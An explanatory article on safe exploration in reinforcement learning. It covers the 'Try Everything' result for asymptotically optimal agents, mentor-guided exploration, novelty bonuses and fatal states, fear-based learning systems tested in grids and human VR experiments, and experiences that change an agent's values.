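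### A guarantee that requires trying everything

An agent has the guarantee of asymptotic optimality if, in every environment of some class, the value of its policy converges to the best value still available from wherever the agent is now. An agent that has fallen into a pit where every action brings a reward of 0 meets this standard, because no policy could do better from there.

Cohen and colleagues use a very large class that includes every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are on the same scale, so a reward of 1 at every future step has a value of 1. Their "No Heaven" assumption is that no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximal rewards forever.

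Suppose the agent has two levers. Lever A always gives 0.5. Lever B gives 0, and each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, after which every reward is 0. The agent doesn't know any of this. It pulls B 20 times, gets nothing, and never pulls it again. That seems sensible, but it breaks the guarantee:

1. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the first until the 21st pull of B, which brings a reward of 1 at that step and at every later one.
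2. A program could simulate this environment, so it belongs to the class.
3. The agent's experience so far fits both environments equally well. It therefore acts the same way in both, and never makes the 21st pull.
4. In the second environment, it earns 0.5 per step forever when it could earn 1. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

The same argument works for any number of pulls, so the agent must keep pulling B for as long as it exists. It has a 37% chance of surviving 100 pulls and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. Its chance of surviving forever is zero. The last step of the argument depends on the No Heaven assumption, because if lever A already gave 1 every time, no imaginary environment could offer more, and the agent could safely ignore B.

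Cohen and colleagues prove this in their "Try Everything" lemma, which covers any plan that a program could carry out, for any number of steps, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. The lemma implies that an asymptotically optimal agent that was repeatedly on rooftops would eventually jump.

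### What the theorem leaves open

The full theorem covers any event, not just destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities with a real chance of bringing it about. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second possibility "incapacitation". They reason that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it had no way left to destroy itself. A chess program, however, satisfies the theorem without being incapacitated, because it never had a way to destroy itself.

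The theorem sets no deadline either. If the agent pulls lever B with a probability of 1/t on step t, it will make about 14 pulls in its first million steps, and it has an even chance of surviving for 10³⁰ steps. (This schedule would be enough for the two levers but not for the whole class, which includes environments where opportunities to learn are extremely rare.)

An agent without the guarantee can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian planner with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and two actions. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The planner assigns a 50% chance to the switch never happening and a 25% chance to the action giving 1 from the first step. Trying this action once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59, which is more than 0.5, so the planner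 should explore.

If the planner tries the action again at step 100 and still gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never produce a reward. Another attempt is now worth at most 0.46, so the planner stops trying. This is the break-even calculation from the two-option choice, with a guaranteed reward to lose. The planner may be wrong, and if so it will never find out. Cohen and colleagues think giving up is reasonable, since the alternative is to try everything.

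Designers could also keep the guarantee but limit it to a smaller class of environments. If they can rule out in advance any world where the 21st pull brings endless reward, the second step of the argument fails. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the agents that played Pitfall! or searched mazes, because none of them has a guarantee that covers every computable environment.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

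Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It usually takes the action its current beliefs favour, but sometimes it hands control to a mentor for a while and watches what happens. It is more likely to do this when the expected information gain about both the environment and the mentor's habits is high.

They proved two results about Mentee, provided that it places little weight on the very distant future. First, its probability of asking for help falls to zero, because it starts with finite uncertainty and so can't keep expecting to learn a lot from the mentor. Second, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. By the time it stops asking, it can accurately predict what it would earn by copying the mentor, so it would switch to the mentor's policy if its own were worse.

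The experiments placed Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that often gave a reward of 1. An agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step forever after. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor because it could go back to the dispensers it had found. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of its steps.

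This was an easy test of safety, since the mentor already knew every trap. A human mentor may not recognise every danger, and Mentee can still run into one when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor. The guarantee is also much weaker than the one it replaces. If the mentor never touched lever B, Mentee might never touch it either, even if it were excellent.

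### A fatal state is always new

A novelty bonus makes irreversible outcomes more dangerous. Suppose an agent with only one life faces ten doors, nine harmless and one fatal. The agent gets a bonus of 1/√N for opening a door for the Nth time, and always chooses the door with the largest bonus. The bonus for each safe door drops from 1 to 0.71 once the agent has opened it. The bonus for the fatal door stays at 1 for as long as the agent is alive, because opening that door would kill it.

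The agent therefore opens a new door every time, and it dies on opening 5.5 on average and by the tenth at the latest. An agent that picked doors at random would last ten openings on average and have a 35% chance of surviving the first ten. The novelty seeker does worse because safe doors lose their novelty once opened, so it moves on to untried doors, which are increasingly likely to be fatal. A large penalty for dying doesn't help if the agent can learn about the penalty only by dying. If the agent could restart after dying, the novelty bonus for the fatal door would fade as it does for the other doors.

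This argument is weaker for an agent that can recognise a danger. If the fatal door looks like a door the agent has seen kill something else, a bonus based on similarity will be smaller, and a planner may predict the result. An agent that expects an average bonus of 0.1 per step for the rest of its life, with γ at 0.99, would lose 9.9 in discounted future bonuses by dying, so it would not enter a state it knew to be fatal for a bonus of 1. The danger comes from fatal states that the agent can't tell apart from harmless new ones.

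There is some related evidence from Cohen and colleagues' grid, where two of the three agents that fell into traps explored for information gain. Information gain is a better reason to explore than novelty, but it didn't protect these agents.

### A separate memory for pain

One way to protect an agent is to give it a warning signal that counteracts curiosity. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes a danger detector that lowers the agent's reward when a catastrophe seems only a few steps away. In one simple game, every agent with a detector that looked five steps ahead stopped dying within 14 runs. But the detector learned from the agent's own catastrophes, so it would not help an agent that cannot survive its first one.

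An animal can often learn from pain before it meets anything fatal. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, built an agent with two learning systems to imitate this. The first is an ordinary reinforcement learner, which estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s. The second is a fear system. It ignores rewards and estimates only how much punishment will follow from being in the state, Vₚ(s), which it stores as a positive number. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, gives the rule for combining them. The agent's preference for an action is

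(1 − ω) × Q(s, a) + ω × Vₚ(s) if the action is a withdrawal, and

(1 − ω) × Q(s, a) if it is not.

The weight ω (omega) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the fear system influences the choice. The agent usually takes the action with the higher preference.

Suppose going forward has a Q of 1.0, withdrawing has a Q of 0.6, and the expected punishment is 0.5. With ω at 0, the agent goes forward. With ω at 0.5, its preference is 0.5 for going forward and 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 for withdrawing, so it withdraws. It switches at an ω of about 0.44. A later reward can make up for pain on the way to it in Q, but not in Vₚ.

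### What caution costs

Mahajan and colleagues tested the agent in a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of 0.1 in each painful cell. One move in ten went in a direction the agent hadn't chosen. Over 1,000 episodes, raising ω to 0.5 reduced the total pain but increased the number of steps the agent needed. With ω at 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures. It avoided painful cells so strongly that it stopped heading for the goal, and because the episode ended only at the goal, it kept entering painful cells by accident.

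Fear can also keep an agent from learning about good options. In a T-shaped maze, the larger of two rewards lay behind a painful patch but was still slightly better after accounting for the pain. The agent without fear went to the two rewards about equally often. With more fear, the agent sampled the painful side less and never learned how valuable it was, much like in the hot stove effect.

Unpleasant exploration can also help protect the body. In a model from Mahajan's thesis, it makes sense for an injured animal to investigate its injury despite the immediate pain, because this tells the animal about its condition. If the animal avoids this information, the pain may become chronic.

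Mahajan and colleagues therefore let ω change with experience. The agent keeps a running average Ω of how wrong its predictions have been, ignoring whether the results were better or worse than it expected, and sets

ω = min(κΩ, 1),

where κ is a constant. If κ is 2 and the average error is 0.4, ω is 0.8, and the agent in the example withdraws. Once the average error has fallen to 0.1, ω is 0.2, and the agent goes forward.

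In the grid, this flexible agent suffered almost as little pain as the agent with ω fixed at 0.5, and needed far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 because the random moves kept some of its predictions wrong. The researchers compared it with fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but not with one near 0.42, so some of the improvement may have come from a well-chosen average weight rather than from flexibility. They also tuned κ for each environment, and claim only that some value of κ works well.

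The agent's starting state is more of a problem when a danger is irreversible. Its Ω and Vₚ both began at 0, so it had no fear until something had gone wrong. It had learned which moves counted as withdrawals only because the researchers had first trained it in the same grid, with punishments and no rewards. They treat this training as a stand-in for evolution. Evolution can give an animal a fear of something it has never met, but only because that danger killed or injured many earlier animals. In another of the researchers' grids, a predator killed the agent on contact, but the agent came back in the next episode.

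### Touching virtual jellyfish

Mahajan and colleagues then looked for flexible fear in 28 people, who wore virtual-reality headsets and faced a series of jellyfish in four colours. On each of 240 trials, participants had to either touch the jellyfish or pull their hand back, and could get a painful electric shock. Touching was the correct response for one colour and pulling back was correct for another, and the correct response prevented a shock 80% of the time. For the other two colours, the chance of a shock was 50% whatever people did during the first half of the trials, but in the second half these colours also had a correct response.

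People got 89 shocks on average. Responding at random would have brought about 120, and responding correctly whenever possible about 66.

The researchers compared models by a score that estimates how badly each would predict new choices. A model without the fear system scored 7,960. Adding the fear system with a fixed weight reduced the score only to 7,948, while letting the weight vary with uncertainty reduced it to 7,864. The flexible model also ranked first when the researchers included reaction times.

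More direct tests did not confirm this. If fear biases people towards pulling back, they should make more mistakes with the jellyfish they ought to touch. This bias narrowly missed statistical significance in the first half (p = 0.0504), and there was no sign that it shrank later, when people had more control (p = 0.76). The tests on reaction times were not significant either. Mahajan and colleagues attribute these results to noisy measures, since they had no way to tell a fearful mistake from a random one.

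The jellyfish also only became more predictable, so anything else that declined with practice could be mistaken for a falling fear weight. The researchers say a stricter test would make some colours less predictable in the second half. They also accept that a single learning system with greater sensitivity to punishment might produce similar behaviour. The model comparison is therefore modest evidence for flexible fear. The study also used only shocks that people had agreed they could tolerate.

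### Learning to fear death from examples

Some dangers cause no pain until they kill, so an agent can't rely on pain as a warning. In many simulations, even death brings no penalty, because the episode just ends. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to use examples to teach an agent to fear this kind of death, as a parent might warn a child about a busy road.

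Their agent had to walk along a pavement to a goal in a simulated street, seeing only what was in front of it. If it stepped into the road, the episode ended without a penalty. The researchers first trained a memory network on 38 short sequences of images in which someone approached the road and 38 in which they didn't. As the agent moved, the network compared the agent's last three views with these examples. If the estimated probability that the agent was approaching the road exceeded a threshold, the agent received a negative intrinsic reward.

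The table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes. An episode could last at most 150 steps.

| Agent | Steps per episode | Fear penalty per episode | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | −29.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | −9.5 | 0.001 |

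With the two lower thresholds, the agent survived somewhat longer than it did without fear, but it didn't learn to reach the goal. Its average reward was never above 0.001, while earlier methods that started from a known good policy reached 0.769. These rewards don't support Sanchez and colleagues' description of their agent as able to solve environments like this one.

The agent that learned from single images died much sooner than the agent with no fear. Sanchez and colleagues explain that its network always produced at least a small penalty, whatever the agent saw. The best policy was therefore to walk into the road, as Martin and colleagues' theorem predicts when all rewards are negative. A fear signal has to fall to zero in safe places, or it can lead the agent to seek death.

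Unlike a novelty bonus or an agent's own experience of pain, examples let the agent learn about a fatal state without entering it. But they can protect it only from dangers that someone already knows about. To make the 38 sequences, the researchers steered an agent in the simulator towards a road they already knew was dangerous.

### Experiences that change what an agent values

An experience can also be irreversible if the agent survives but its preferences change. Reinforcement learning makes this possible because a reward makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever led to it, so trying a very rewarding activity once can redirect later behaviour.

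Suppose an agent values painting at 1 a day, and γ is 0.99 per day, so a lifetime of painting is worth 100. A drug gives a reward of 5 on each day the agent takes it. If the agent tries the drug once, it has a 30% chance of taking the drug every day from then on and a 70% chance of going back to painting. The expected total reward from trying the drug is 5 + 0.3 × 495 + 0.7 × 99, or about 223. But by the agent's present values only painting counts, so trying the drug reduces the total from 100 to about 69.

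A planner that maximises total reward takes the drug because the experience would be extremely rewarding. A planner that judges the future by its current values refuses, even though it knows it would be glad of the drug later. It refuses because the reward would change its values, not because it expects the experience to be painful.

Participants in an online discussion of reinforcement learning have conjectured that human curiosity works partly in this way. They suggested that people first learn a general habit of trying new things in case they are good. People then sometimes have the unpleasant experience of noticing that something has changed their values for the worse, and the habit gradually narrows to new things that don't seem likely to do that. This could explain why someone might be curious about mathematics and art but not about living as a criminal. The conjecture has no experimental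 support, and its proponents were unsure whether it would apply to artificial agents.

Most people have simpler reasons to avoid a life of crime, such as prison and the harm to victims, which would apply even if crime left their values unchanged. Scrivner's questionnaire showed that many people are curious about crime from a distance. This fits the conjecture if reading about a murderer seems unlikely to change the reader's values, but it fits an ordinary wish to stay safe equally well.

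The proposed learning process also has a gap, because people can learn from a bad change in their values only if they still see it as bad afterwards. Someone who regrets an addiction can learn from it, but someone whose values have changed completely may be content with the result, and then nothing discourages the next experiment. The habit would therefore protect people least against complete changes, which are the hardest to undo.

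Researchers could test the conjecture by describing unfamiliar experiences to people and asking how curious they are about each one. Some descriptions would mention that the experience often changes what people care about, while others would mention a different lasting harm that people rate as equally bad. If the conjecture is right, people should be less curious about the experiences that often change what people care about.
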